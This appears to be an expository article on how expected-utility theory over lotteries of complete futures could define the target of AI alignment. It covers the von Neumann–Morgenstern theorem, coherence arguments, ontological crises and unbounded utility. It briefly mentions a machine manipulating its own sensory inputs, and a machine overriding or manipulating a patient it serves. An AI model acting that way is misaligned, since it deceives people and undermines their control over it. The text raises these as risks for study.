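# Preferences over lotteries of future world-states as the target of AI alignment

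## What it means to have preferences over lotteries of futures

A preference over lotteries of futures is a judgement that one probability distribution over ways the world could go is at least as good as another. Economists have used rankings of lotteries since the 1940s to describe what a person wants when the results of their actions are uncertain. Some AI researchers now use rankings of lotteries whose prizes are whole futures to define what an artificial intelligence should serve. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines human objectives as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

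Russell offers the phrase as the technical wording of an everyday idea. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a designer writes down a fixed goal and the machine pursues it. For example, a route-finder minimises a cost function, and a reinforcement learner maximises a sum of rewards. Russell argues that outside artificial settings such as a Go board, designers have very little chance of specifying the goal completely and correctly, and that a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm. He proposes machines that pursue people's objectives instead. Because those objectives are in people, the machine starts out uncertain about them and has to gather evidence. A precise version of this proposal must define what the machine is uncertain about, and Russell suggests the ranking of lotteries.

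### Futures, lotteries and rankings

A complete future, or outcome, is a full description of how the world goes from now on, including the path it takes and where it ends. Three simple examples are enough to show how the theory works, though real futures would be far more detailed and numerous. In future A, living standards rise everywhere to the level of a rich country. In future B, they stay roughly where they are. In future C, the world falls into a long depression.

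A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Any action with an uncertain result amounts to a lottery once someone assigns probabilities to the futures it might lead to. A reform with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C is a lottery, and so is B for certain, which puts all the probability on one future. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, writes a lottery as a function p that gives each outcome x in a finite set a non-negative probability p(x), with the probabilities adding up to one. The theory takes these probabilities as known, as they are for a roulette wheel, and does not explain where they come from when the outcomes are whole futures.

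Two lotteries can be combined into a third. Suppose lottery p gives futures A, B and C the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while lottery q gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If a device selects p with probability 0.6 and q otherwise, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Li's definition treats this two-stage gamble and the one-stage lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the same object. *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, by Stefánsson, states this equivalence as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. In Stefánsson's example, a £5,000 prize for three heads in a row is worth exactly as much as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight balls, since each has a one in eight chance. Some critics object that treating such gambles as equivalent leaves out people who like or dislike gambling itself.

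A preference ordering is a relation between pairs of lotteries, written p ≿ q when the person judges p to be at least as good as q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines two more relations in terms of this one. A person strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p is at least as good as q but q is not at least as good as p. A person is indifferent between them, written p ~ q, when each is at least as good as the other. Indifference is a judgement that the two are equally good, which is different from having no idea how to compare them.

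### Why a ranking of sure outcomes is not enough

If a person prefers future A to B and B to C, that ranking is enough to guide a machine that can bring about any one of the three with certainty. But actions seldom have certain results, and the ranking doesn't determine whether the person would prefer B for certain or a lottery with a good chance of A and a small chance of C.

Assigning numbers to the ranked outcomes does not solve this, because the ranking determines only which numbers are larger. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the four outcomes keep the same order, so the new numbers describe the ranking just as well. But the averages are now 3 and 5,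 so the second gamble looks better.

In the seventeenth century, as Russell recounts, the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should act to maximise the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced the money at stake with an inner quantity that he called utility. At the start of the twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the "ordinalists", asked how anyone could measure this quantity. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, illustrates the difficulty. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk has revealed an order, and the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit it, but so do 100, 0 and −8. If the order is all there is, then advice to maximise average utility has no definite content, which was once a serious objection to the idea.

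Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, solved this problem in 1926. Choices between uncertain prospects carry more information than choices between certain outcomes, because we can ask how large a risk of getting milk the person would accept for a chance of tea when they could have coffee for certain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in their 1944 book on game theory. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* describes the change as a move from Bernoulli's utility of wealth to an expected utility of lotteries, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from assumptions about people's preferences.

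### The four axioms

Decision theorists call those assumptions axioms. The usual modern version has four, which apply to all lotteries p, q and r over a fixed set of outcomes.

- Completeness: either p ≿ q or q ≿ p. Offered B for certain or an even chance of A and C, the person finds one of them better or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.
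- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse than q. A near-certainty of A with a minute risk of C beats B, and a near-certainty of C with a minute hope of A does not.
- Independence: p ≿ q exactly when a mixture of p with r is at least as good as a mixture of q with r, provided the probability of r is the same in both and is less than one. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

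Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, and people often violate independence, but there is an argument for each axiom. The argument for transitivity is that someone with intransitive preferences can be exploited through trade. Suppose a person finds Y at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, but strictly prefers X to Z. If she holds X, she is willing to swap it for Y, then swap Y for Z, and then pay a small sum to swap Z for X. Each trade fits her preferences, but she ends up with what she had at the start, minus the payment. Someone could repeat the cycle until she ran out of money, which is why this is called a money pump.

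Under continuity, no future can be so bad that even the smallest probability of it is too much to accept for a modest gain. Many people say at first that they would never take any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of a fatal accident. This reply works well for everyday risks but is less decisive when C is the end of civilisation, since a person might hold on reflection that no ordinary improvement justifies any added risk of that. Such a person's preferences violate continuity, and no utility function of the kind described below can represent them.

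The reason for the independence axiom is that a lottery yields only one of its outcomes. A left shoe is more valuable to someone who also has the right one, but nobody gets both A and C from one coin toss, so what happens on tails should not change how a person ranks the possibilities on heads. Fishburn and Wakker reconstructed the axiom's history from papers and correspondence in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom. It first appeared in print in 1950, in articles by Jacob Marschak and John Nash, and its absence from the original book caused great confusion until Malinvaud explained the omission in 1952. The book's axioms mix classes of equally good lotteries, whereas later authors mix single lotteries. Mixing classes makes sense only if replacing one lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes the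 mixture's value, which is already a form of independence.

### From the ranking to a utility function

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with arithmetic. Let the number of outcomes be finite. Then a ranking of all the lotteries over those outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, with a number u(x) for each outcome x, such that

p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

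Each sum runs over all the outcomes and is the expected utility of a lottery, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. The function u is the person's utility function. The proof Li sets out constructs u step by step, and the steps show what its numbers stand for.

The construction begins with the sure outcomes. Completeness and transitivity put them in a single order, and because there are finitely many, at least one is best and at least one is worst. Let A be a best one and C a worst one. If the person finds A and C equally good, she finds everything equally good, and u can be zero throughout. Otherwise, set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

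The mixtures of A and C now provide a scale for measuring preferences. Let M(α) be the lottery that gives A with probability α and C with probability 1 − α. By independence, a higher α is always better. For example, M(0.8) and M(0.7) both contain a 70% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. They differ only in the remaining 10%, which goes to A in M(0.8) and to C in M(0.7). Since the person prefers A to C, she prefers M(0.8) to M(0.7).

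The next step is to place B on the stick. Suppose B lies strictly between A and C. By continuity, M(α) is better than B for some values of α and worse for others. Because a higher α is always better, there is a single threshold, α*, above which M(α) is better than B and below which it is worse. If M(α*) were strictly better than B, continuity would allow a little more of C in the mixture while keeping it better than B, so the threshold would be lower than α*, a contradiction. The mirror-image argument shows that M(α*) cannot be strictly worse than B. By completeness, the person is therefore indifferent between M(α*) and B, and α* is the utility of B: u(B) = α*.

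We can extend utility from futures to lotteries by replacing each future in a lottery with the mixture of A and C that the person finds equally good. By independence, she is indifferent to each replacement, and by transitivity, she is indifferent between the original lottery and the final result, which is a gamble on A and C alone. For example, if u(B) = 0.7 and a fourth future, D, has utility 0.2, an even chance of B and D becomes an even chance of M(0.7) and M(0.2), which gives A with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. The person is therefore indifferent between the original lottery and M(0.45), and 0.45 is also the lottery's expected utility. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best future in the gamble between best and worst that she finds equally good, so ranking lotteries by expected utility means ranking those gambles by their chance of A.

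The argument derives averaging from the axioms, chiefly independence, without assuming that people ought to take averages. The converse is easier to prove. If a person ranks lotteries by the averages of fixed numbers assigned to their outcomes, she can compare any two lotteries, her preferences are never circular, and small enough changes in probability never reverse her strict preferences. Independence also holds, because a component common to both lotteries adds the same amount to both averages and so does not affect their ranking.

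*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalizes the theorem's proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies each inference in a proof. Li's 2025 paper does the same in a similar program, Lean 4. Li divides the independence axiom into a clause for strict preference and a clause for indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the textbook axiom. Because the proof has been verified, any dispute about the theorem's use has to be about the axioms or the interpretation of u.

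### One order, two choices

Suppose a person is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery of 70% A and 30% C. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the construction gives u(B) = 0.7. A machine acting on her behalf can leave things alone, which leads to B, or carry out a reform that leads to A with probability 80% and to C with probability 20%. The expected utility of the reform is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is more than 0.7, so the reform is better by her own ranking.

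Suppose a neighbour also ranks A above B and B above C, but is indifferent between B and the gamble only when the chance of A reaches 90%. For him, u(B) = 0.9. The reform still has an expected utility of 0.8, so a machine acting for him should leave things alone. The two people would agree about every choice between sure futures but disagree about the reform.

The difference lies in the size of the steps between the futures. For the woman, rising from B to A is a gain of 0.3 and falling from B to C is a loss of 0.7. Under the reform, her expected gain is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. For her neighbour, the rise is a gain of only 0.1 and the fall is a loss of 0.9, so his expected gain is 0.08 and his expected loss is 0.18. In both cases, the machine only has to determine whether u(B) is above or below 0.8, not its exact value.

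With three futures, the single number u(B) determines every comparison between lotteries, because a lottery's score is its probability of A plus u(B) times its probability of B. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short note for AI safety readers, says the interesting part of the theorem is that one number per outcome encodes a person's preferences over uncountably many lotteries. This matters for Russell's proposal because a machine could never ask about every lottery. If the axioms hold, it can work out the comparisons it hasn't asked about from the utilities of the outcomes.

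### What the numbers measure

The choice of 1 for the best future and 0 for the worst was a convention. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves every comparison of expected utilities unchanged. Under v = 4u + 1, for example, A has utility 5, C has 1, and the woman's utility for B is 3.8. The reform's expected utility is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, which is still higher than B's.

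No other changes preserve the ranking of lotteries. Let v be any function whose averages reproduce the person's ranking. Since she is indifferent between x and the mixture M(u(x)), both must have the same expected value under v, so v(x) = u(x)v(A) + (1 − u(x))v(C). This equals a·u(x) + b, with a = v(A) − v(C) and b = v(C). Squaring the utilities, for example, preserves the order of the futures but changes the order of the lotteries. It would lower the woman's utility for B from 0.7 to 0.49, so a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of C would rank above B, contrary to her preference.

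Utility is usually compared to temperature, and *Preference* works through the comparison. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so whether one day is twice as hot as another depends on the scale, but the relative size of temperature differences does not. Likewise, calling one future twice as good as another because its utility is twice as large is meaningless, but the woman's B lies seven-tenths of the way from C to A on every permissible scale.

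C has utility 0 because it is the worst future on the list, and it might be dreadful or merely dull. Zero therefore doesn't mark a boundary between good futures and bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank lotteries in exactly the same way, though the options range from a living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their utility functions are still identical. Without further assumptions, we therefore can't compare one person's utilities with another's, which is a serious problem for a machine that serves more than one person.

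Utility represents what a person prefers, not how happy she would be or how morally good the outcome is. A mother may prefer a future in which she is less content and her children are safe to one in which she is happier and they are in danger. The future she prefers has the higher utility. A cruel person's ranking can satisfy all four axioms, and his utility function will then assign its highest values to cruel futures. The theorem does not solve the problem of evil individuals' preferences, which Russell counts among the open problems for his approach.

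Critics dispute whether utility measures how strongly a person desires each outcome, because the method infers utility entirely from attitudes to risk. The neighbour's 0.9 may mean that he finds B almost as good as A, or that he finds B middling and hates to gamble. Stefánsson describes a case critics raise in which two people both insist that every extra pound is worth the same to them. One eagerly accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100 and the other turns it down, simply because one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. Expected utility theory can represent the refusal only by giving that person a utility function on which each extra pound is worth less than the last, which contradicts what he says.

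Economists have traditionally answered that the utility function only has to describe and predict choices, so it does not matter which psychological explanation is true. Philosophers reply that anyone who recommends an option because it has the highest expected utility is treating utility as something that exists before the choice. This disagreement makes little difference for a machine that only has to follow one person's ranking, since both views lead to the same act. It matters much more when someone uses the numbers for another purpose, such as weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

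The ranking itself could be a record of choices or a set of judgements. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition identify preference with choice, which makes completeness almost automatic, because a person who faces two options always ends up with one of them. Most philosophers understand preference as a judgement that explains choice but can differ from it. The chapter *Preference* gives an example of why large outcomes make it hard to measure preferences by choices. Suppose someone cares about peace in Syria and about being able to play the piano. Measuring her utilities by her choices would mean offering her a lottery with a one-in-four chance of peace in Syria and a three-in-four chance of piano-playing. If she believed the offer was real, her picture of the world would already have changed, and her choice would reflect the new picture. Complete futures are a more extreme case,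 since nobody will ever be offered a choice between them. Russell's phrase makes sense only if preferences are judgements, and he accordingly treats what people do, from their purchases to their institutions, as imperfect evidence of what they prefer.

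## Whole futures as the things being ranked

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem works for outcomes of any kind, from cups of tea to histories of the universe, so anyone who uses it to define what a machine should serve has to decide what the outcomes are. Most reinforcement learning assigns a value to each momentary state of the world, and the machine tries to maximize the total over time. Another option is to rank only the world's final state. Russell instead uses "complete futures", so each outcome is a whole history. This lets the theory express much more but makes it much harder to test.

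### Why the path matters

Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will visit his grave every spring, and nobody else knows of the promise. She keeps it in one future and stays at home in another. Two centuries later, no trace of the visits remains, and the two worlds are identical. A utility function over final states must therefore assign both futures the same value. But the woman strictly prefers the future in which she keeps her promise, and she is not confused to do so.

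Adding up the values of momentary states helps a little, since each visit happens at a particular moment, but it fails when a person cares about a pattern that stretches across many moments. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to settle whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readings may have been lost or forged. Ngo takes a second example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which a musician wants to play all of a great song and would not be satisfied to play the final note while falsely believing that he had already played the rest. Ngo adds that people who care about duties or virtues rank histories rather than states,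 and that almost everyone cares about them to some extent.

If we enlarge the state to include a perfect record of everything that has happened so far, each state determines the whole history, so ranking these states is equivalent to ranking histories.

Making outcomes complete also keeps a person's beliefs about what will happen out of her utilities. "She gets the job" describes only part of a future, and how much she wants it depends on what would follow. A utility for it would therefore mix how much she likes each life that might come next with how likely she thinks each one is. A complete future settles everything she cares about, so its utility doesn't depend on a forecast. It also removes the need to separate what she wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means, such as money, because the description already includes every consequence of having the money.

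Russell makes such comparisons vivid by imagining that we show a person films of the lives she might lead, from start to finish, and ask which she would pick. This description comes from *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from the book in which Russell proposes that machines learn to predict "which life that person would prefer".

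The reader who wrote the summary doubts that anyone could use the device. One person's possible lives are too many and too detailed for her to take in, and even an enormously powerful computer could not choose among all the possible arrangements of atoms. Someone would have to group the possibilities into manageable types, and it is unclear where to start. Films of the woman's own life would also be narrower than complete futures, because they would leave out things she may care about, such as what happens to her grandchildren after her death or to strangers she will never meet.

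### Any behaviour fits some ranking of histories

If outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Ngo illustrates this with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this kind of journey as an example of incoherence, in support of his claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us. The traveller's preferences are circular if he is ranking cities, but if he is ranking histories, he may simply prefer those in which he makes a round trip and ends up $150 poorer, which is consistent with all four axioms.

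Shah's version of the objection applies to any rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible sequence of events. A utility function can assign 1 to each history in which the agent always follows the rule and 0 to all the others. Following the rule then guarantees the agent an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible, however uncertain its surroundings are. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches.

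Assuming that someone maximises expected utility over histories doesn't let us predict what she will do. This is a practical problem for a machine that learns preferences from behaviour. Suppose a woman has taken an umbrella on every rainy morning this month. She may prefer histories in which she stays dry, or she may prefer histories in which she carries an umbrella on exactly those dates. Both explanations fit everything the machine has observed, but only the first gives her a reason to take an umbrella on the next rainy day.

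The objection is weaker against a ranking that consists of a person's judgements. As Ngo notes, the axioms concern preferences at a single time among outcomes, only one of which will occur, so most of the comparisons are hypothetical. A person's answers to questions can reveal a circular ranking of histories, but her real choices cannot, because each is made at a different time and after a different past. If she ranks three histories in a circle, she violates transitivity, and describing the histories in more detail does not remove the violation.

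To draw conclusions from behaviour alone, we need to restrict what the utility function may depend on. Ngo examines a restriction suggested by reinforcement learning. Each momentary state has a fixed utility, and the total value of being in a state is that utility plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The round trip is then incoherent if the traveller could have stayed where he was. But this restriction rules out the goals of the author and the musician, which seem reasonable. It also doesn't prove the traveller incoherent, because he never returns to exactly the same state. He is slightly older and remembers the journey. To treat his two stays in San Francisco as one outcome, we must ignore those differences, and the axioms do not specify which differences to ignore.

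Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about Shah's openly subjective notion of "goal-directedness" instead. He later wrote that he was no longer confident in his definitions of coherence for states and for histories, though he stood by the broad argument.

Others think the lost content can be recovered. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound, but replies that calling a system a maximiser is meaningful when it helps us predict what the system will do. The twitching creature's utility function doesn't help, because we would have to know every twitch before we could write it down. A preference for staying dry is short to state and also applies to mornings nobody has observed yet. AI Impacts argues that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour,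 because a system that wastes resources does worse by its own goals and so has a reason to change. Training may have a similar effect, since a learner scored on results will lose points for wasted effort.

These replies are plausible, but they all depend on facts about people or machines that aren't part of the theorem. We know many of the relevant facts about people. They care about warmth, safety, company and promises, and hardly anyone cares about the exact pattern of static on a television screen. A machine that starts with such assumptions can learn a good deal about someone's preferences from seeing them carry an umbrella, but if the assumptions are wrong, it will infer the wrong preferences.

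### When the description of the future changes

A utility function is also defined in terms of a model of the world, and a better model may not contain the things the function refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the list of things and states that a model contains. He imagines a machine whose model of the world is classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not refer to them at all. Until it finds a way to translate its goal into the new model, it cannot tell which states are good.

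De Blanc rejects defining utility over the machine's own sensory inputs, although this would avoid the crisis because the inputs keep their meaning when the model changes. We want the machine to affect the world, but its inputs are only a proxy for the world, and the machine might learn to manipulate them.

His alternative is to translate the old goal mathematically. Each model is a finite set of hidden states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the machine observes in each one. He looks for a map φ that assigns to every state s of the new model a probability distribution over the states t of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities:

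U_new(s) = Σ φ(t given s) · U_old(t).

De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map in the opposite direction. With these maps, one can translate a state from either model into the other, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. The result should be close to the direct prediction. The two models' predictions of what the machine will observe should also match. De Blanc measures the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps that minimize the total.

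He tested this on a corridor. The machine's model of the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its model is then corrected to five squares. The best result from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and matched the middle square to the two old interior squares with probabilities of about one half each. The translated utility was 1 for the rightmost square and 0 for every other, which is what most people would expect.

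De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The example is also an easy one, because the goal concerned the end of the corridor, which the machine could observe directly, and this gave the translation a fixed reference point. A person who wants her friends to flourish is using the concepts of a friend and of flourishing, and a machine that models physics or neurons has no sensor reading for either. She may have a definite ranking of complete futures in her own terms, but the machine cannot yet match those futures to the ones in its model.

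### Ranking events instead

Perhaps nobody needs to rank complete histories. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility, in which a possible world is a full physical configuration of the universe and preferences are a computable function that gives each world a number. Under this view, if the universe consists of quarks and a person cares about beauty, her utility function must contain a beauty-detector that works on quarks.

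Demski prefers a framework that takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It starts from events, meaning anything a person can think of as being true or false, such as "my daughter recovers" or "it rains in Leeds tomorrow". Each event has a probability and a desirability, which is how welcome the news would be that the event is true. The two numbers have to fit together. If events E and F cannot both happen, then

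des(E or F) = [P(E)·des(E) + P(F)·des(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)].

In a theory of worlds, we calculate the desirability of an event by averaging over the worlds in which it is true. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework starts with the desirabilities of events and doesn't require fully specified worlds, and every event can have further details. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function over worlds, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. Starting with events would also ease the difficulty with Russell's films, since a mother can say how much she wants her daughter to recover without first surveying every history in which that happens.

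In Demski's main example, you receive 10 units of utility if you ever push a button and −10 if you never do. You may push it on any day, so waiting one more day never matters, but if you wait forever you lose. The preference is easy to understand, yet no program can compute it from a complete history. Write a history as an endless string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day you push the button and 0 on the others. Suppose a program could compute the utility of any history to within one unit. Given all zeros, it has to stop at some point, say after reading a million digits, and print a number close to −10. Now give it a history with a million zeros followed by a 1. The program reads the same million digits and prints the same number, but the right answer is 10.

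An agent that evaluates events has no such trouble in this case. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it ever will push falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, these fall to 1/5 and −6. The agent never has to inspect an infinite history. It will push at once, because an immediate push is certain to be worth 10.

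A reviewer of the essay was not persuaded. Suppose that at the beginning of time someone picks a computer program at random, and that on day n the button goes down if the program halts after exactly n steps. This is easy to simulate day by day. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The shift to events therefore makes some of these preferences manageable and leaves others as hard as before. The reviewer also asked whether we need uncomputable utility functions, and thought that Jeffrey and Bolker offer only a hint of a solution to ontological crises, because they do not say in what language the events are stated or how desirabilities should change with new observations. The reviewer pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, another theory, which keeps the utility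 function and changes how expectations work.

Demski answered that he had combined three points for illustration: that beliefs can attach directly to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities look less strange once they do. The first two seem to survive the reviewer's counterexample, since the usefulness of "my daughter recovers" as an object of preference does not depend on endless strings of digits. The third is weaker, and Demski concedes a further difficulty with it. He would like to let agents update their expectations in any way that no easily computed series of bets could exploit. If delay brings some benefit, such an agent could keep expecting to push the button tomorrow and never push it.

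### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from a person's preferences. He began with the possible states of the world and defined an act by its consequence in each state. Carrying an umbrella, for example, has the consequence "dry but encumbered" in both rain and sunshine. If a person's ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution over the states, and a utility function over the consequences, such that she ranks acts by expected utility. We can infer the probabilities from her choices between bets. If she would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely.

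Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined the two approaches in 1963. In their theory, acts lead to lotteries with known odds, so a person can measure her own beliefs against a roulette wheel. Suppose she prefers future A to future B. A bet gives her A if a certain treaty holds and B if it doesn't, while a spin of the wheel gives her A with a 60% chance and B otherwise. If she is indifferent between the two, her probability that the treaty will hold is 60%.

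Both theories are hard to apply to complete futures. They require the person to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including one that yields a peaceful century in the state where nuclear war breaks out next year. If the consequence is a whole history, that is a contradiction. They also assume that a consequence has the same value in every state. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework needs neither assumption, because it ranks only events that the person considers possible, but it usually cannot separate beliefs from desires completely. Suppose one person thinks a good future and a bad one equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Another thinks the good one three times as likely, with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. The probability-weighted average desirability is zero for both, so both rank the good future first, the prospect of one or the other second, and the bad future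 last. The same adjustment works however finely we divide the two futures, so we could not tell these two people apart even from a full ranking of events.

This matters when a machine has better information than the person it serves. Suppose a patient gives utility 1 to a cure, 0.5 to staying as she is, and 0 to a failed treatment. She thinks the treatment has a 90% chance of working, but the machine has good evidence that the chance is 10%. The treatment's expected utility is 0.9 by her estimate, which is better than staying as she is, but only 0.1 by the machine's, which is worse. She wants the treatment only because she expects a cure, so if the machine's estimate is right, the machine serves her better by using it. A machine that had to use her beliefs could not buy her a lottery ticket that its evidence showed would win, unless it first had time to explain that evidence to her.

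However, the patient cannot check the machine's probabilities herself. An overconfident machine would override her because it calculated that this would give her what she wanted, and she could reasonably want to switch it off. A compromise is to use the probabilities she would have after hearing the machine's evidence. That gives her a say, but a machine that benefits from changing her mind may learn to persuade her instead of informing her. Russell's definition fits best with the machine's own probabilities, because people rank lotteries whose odds are already given, so their rankings supply only the utilities. This is sensible as long as the machine's forecasts deserve trust, and it assumes that the machine can tell which parts of what she says express desires and which express beliefs. Choosing whose probabilities to use is harder when a machine serves several people who disagree about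 them.

### Futures with no upper limit of value

If the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is applied to finitely many outcomes, there is always a best outcome, but there may be no best complete future. If each additional happy century makes a future better by the same amount, then utility has no upper bound, and some lotteries have infinite expected utility, which the theory does not allow.

The oldest example is the St. Petersburg lottery. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, the world gets 2ⁿ happy centuries. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible n adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. The lottery is therefore better than every one of its possible results. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it is better than the certainty of any finite future, which violates continuity. And if we add an extra century to every result, the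 expected utility is still infinite, so expected utility doesn't rank the improved lottery higher.

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proved that no rule for such cases can satisfy three modest conditions. The first, antisymmetry, is that no two lotteries are each strictly better than the other. The second expresses unbounded utility without using numbers. It says that there is a baseline future F₀ and an endless series of futures F₁, F₂, F₃, …, where F₁ is better than F₀ and an even chance of Fₙ₊₁ or F₀ is always better than Fₙ for certain. The third, dominance, is that replacing every prize in a lottery with something strictly better makes the whole lottery strictly better.

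The following lottery shows the conflict. Let L give F₀ with probability 1/3, F₁ with probability 1/3, F₂ with 1/6, F₃ with 1/12, and so on, halving each time. We can improve every prize by replacing F₀ with F₁, and each later future with an even chance of its successor or F₀. The chance of F₁ is again 1/3, because it comes entirely from the old F₀. F₂ receives half of the old chance of F₁, which is 1/6, F₃ receives half of the old chance of F₂, which is 1/12, and so on. The chance of F₀ is now 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + …, which adds up to 1/3. The result is L itself, but because every prize has improved, dominance makes L strictly better than L, which antisymmetry forbids. The argument doesn't use a utility function or assume that the ranking is complete or transitive, so giving up completeness or transitivity would not remove the conflict.

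Other lotteries have no expected value. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, discusses the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/16, and so on. The contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and adding them in different orders can give any total. Expected value theory therefore cannot compare this game with anything else, or even with itself.

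Wilkinson argues that the expected value of our actual future is undefined if its value is the sum of the value of all the lives in it, whenever they occur. His first argument is that someone might one day play a Pasadena game with moral value at stake, and even a tiny probability of that makes the expected value undefined. He accepts that this is open to doubt, since we may know that such a game is physically impossible. He has more trust in a second argument, which models the future beyond the reach of our specific evidence as a growing and dying population of separate civilisations. The conclusion applies to people who value the future as an unlimited sum. Many people don't, and they can avoid the conclusion with a ranking in which each extra billion years matters less than the last.

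The usual reply is that utility has an upper and a lower bound. Then there cannot be an endless series of futures in which each is more than twice as good as the last, measured from the baseline, and the St. Petersburg lottery has a finite value. Decision theory offers support for this reply, since Peter Fishburn showed that Savage's axioms imply a bounded utility function. Wilkinson counts the problem as an argument for some form of risk aversion about moral value, though he also proposes an extension of expected value theory that would let people keep the unlimited sum. A different response is that the universe is finite, so a finite list of futures is enough. But someone unsure of the universe's size may give some probability to every size, which makes her list of futures endless.

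Putting an upper bound on utility also causes problems. Let extinction have utility 0 and the upper limit be 1, and suppose that the future we expect has utility 0.99. Then no prize, however vast, can justify a 2% risk of extinction, because the gamble is worth at most 0.98. Some people will welcome this, but the bound also means that in a future already close to the limit, a trillion further years of happiness for everyone alive would add almost nothing. If the bound applies to the number of happy lives, the importance of saving a million people on Earth depends on how many happy beings live in distant galaxies that we can never affect. The axioms do not determine where the limit lies, so a machine would have to learn it from people who have probably never thought about it.

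## How a machine could learn and serve one person's ranking

Before asking how a machine could learn a person's ranking, we need to know what it would mean for the machine to serve it. AI safety researchers have given different answers.

### Sharing her ranking or trying to help

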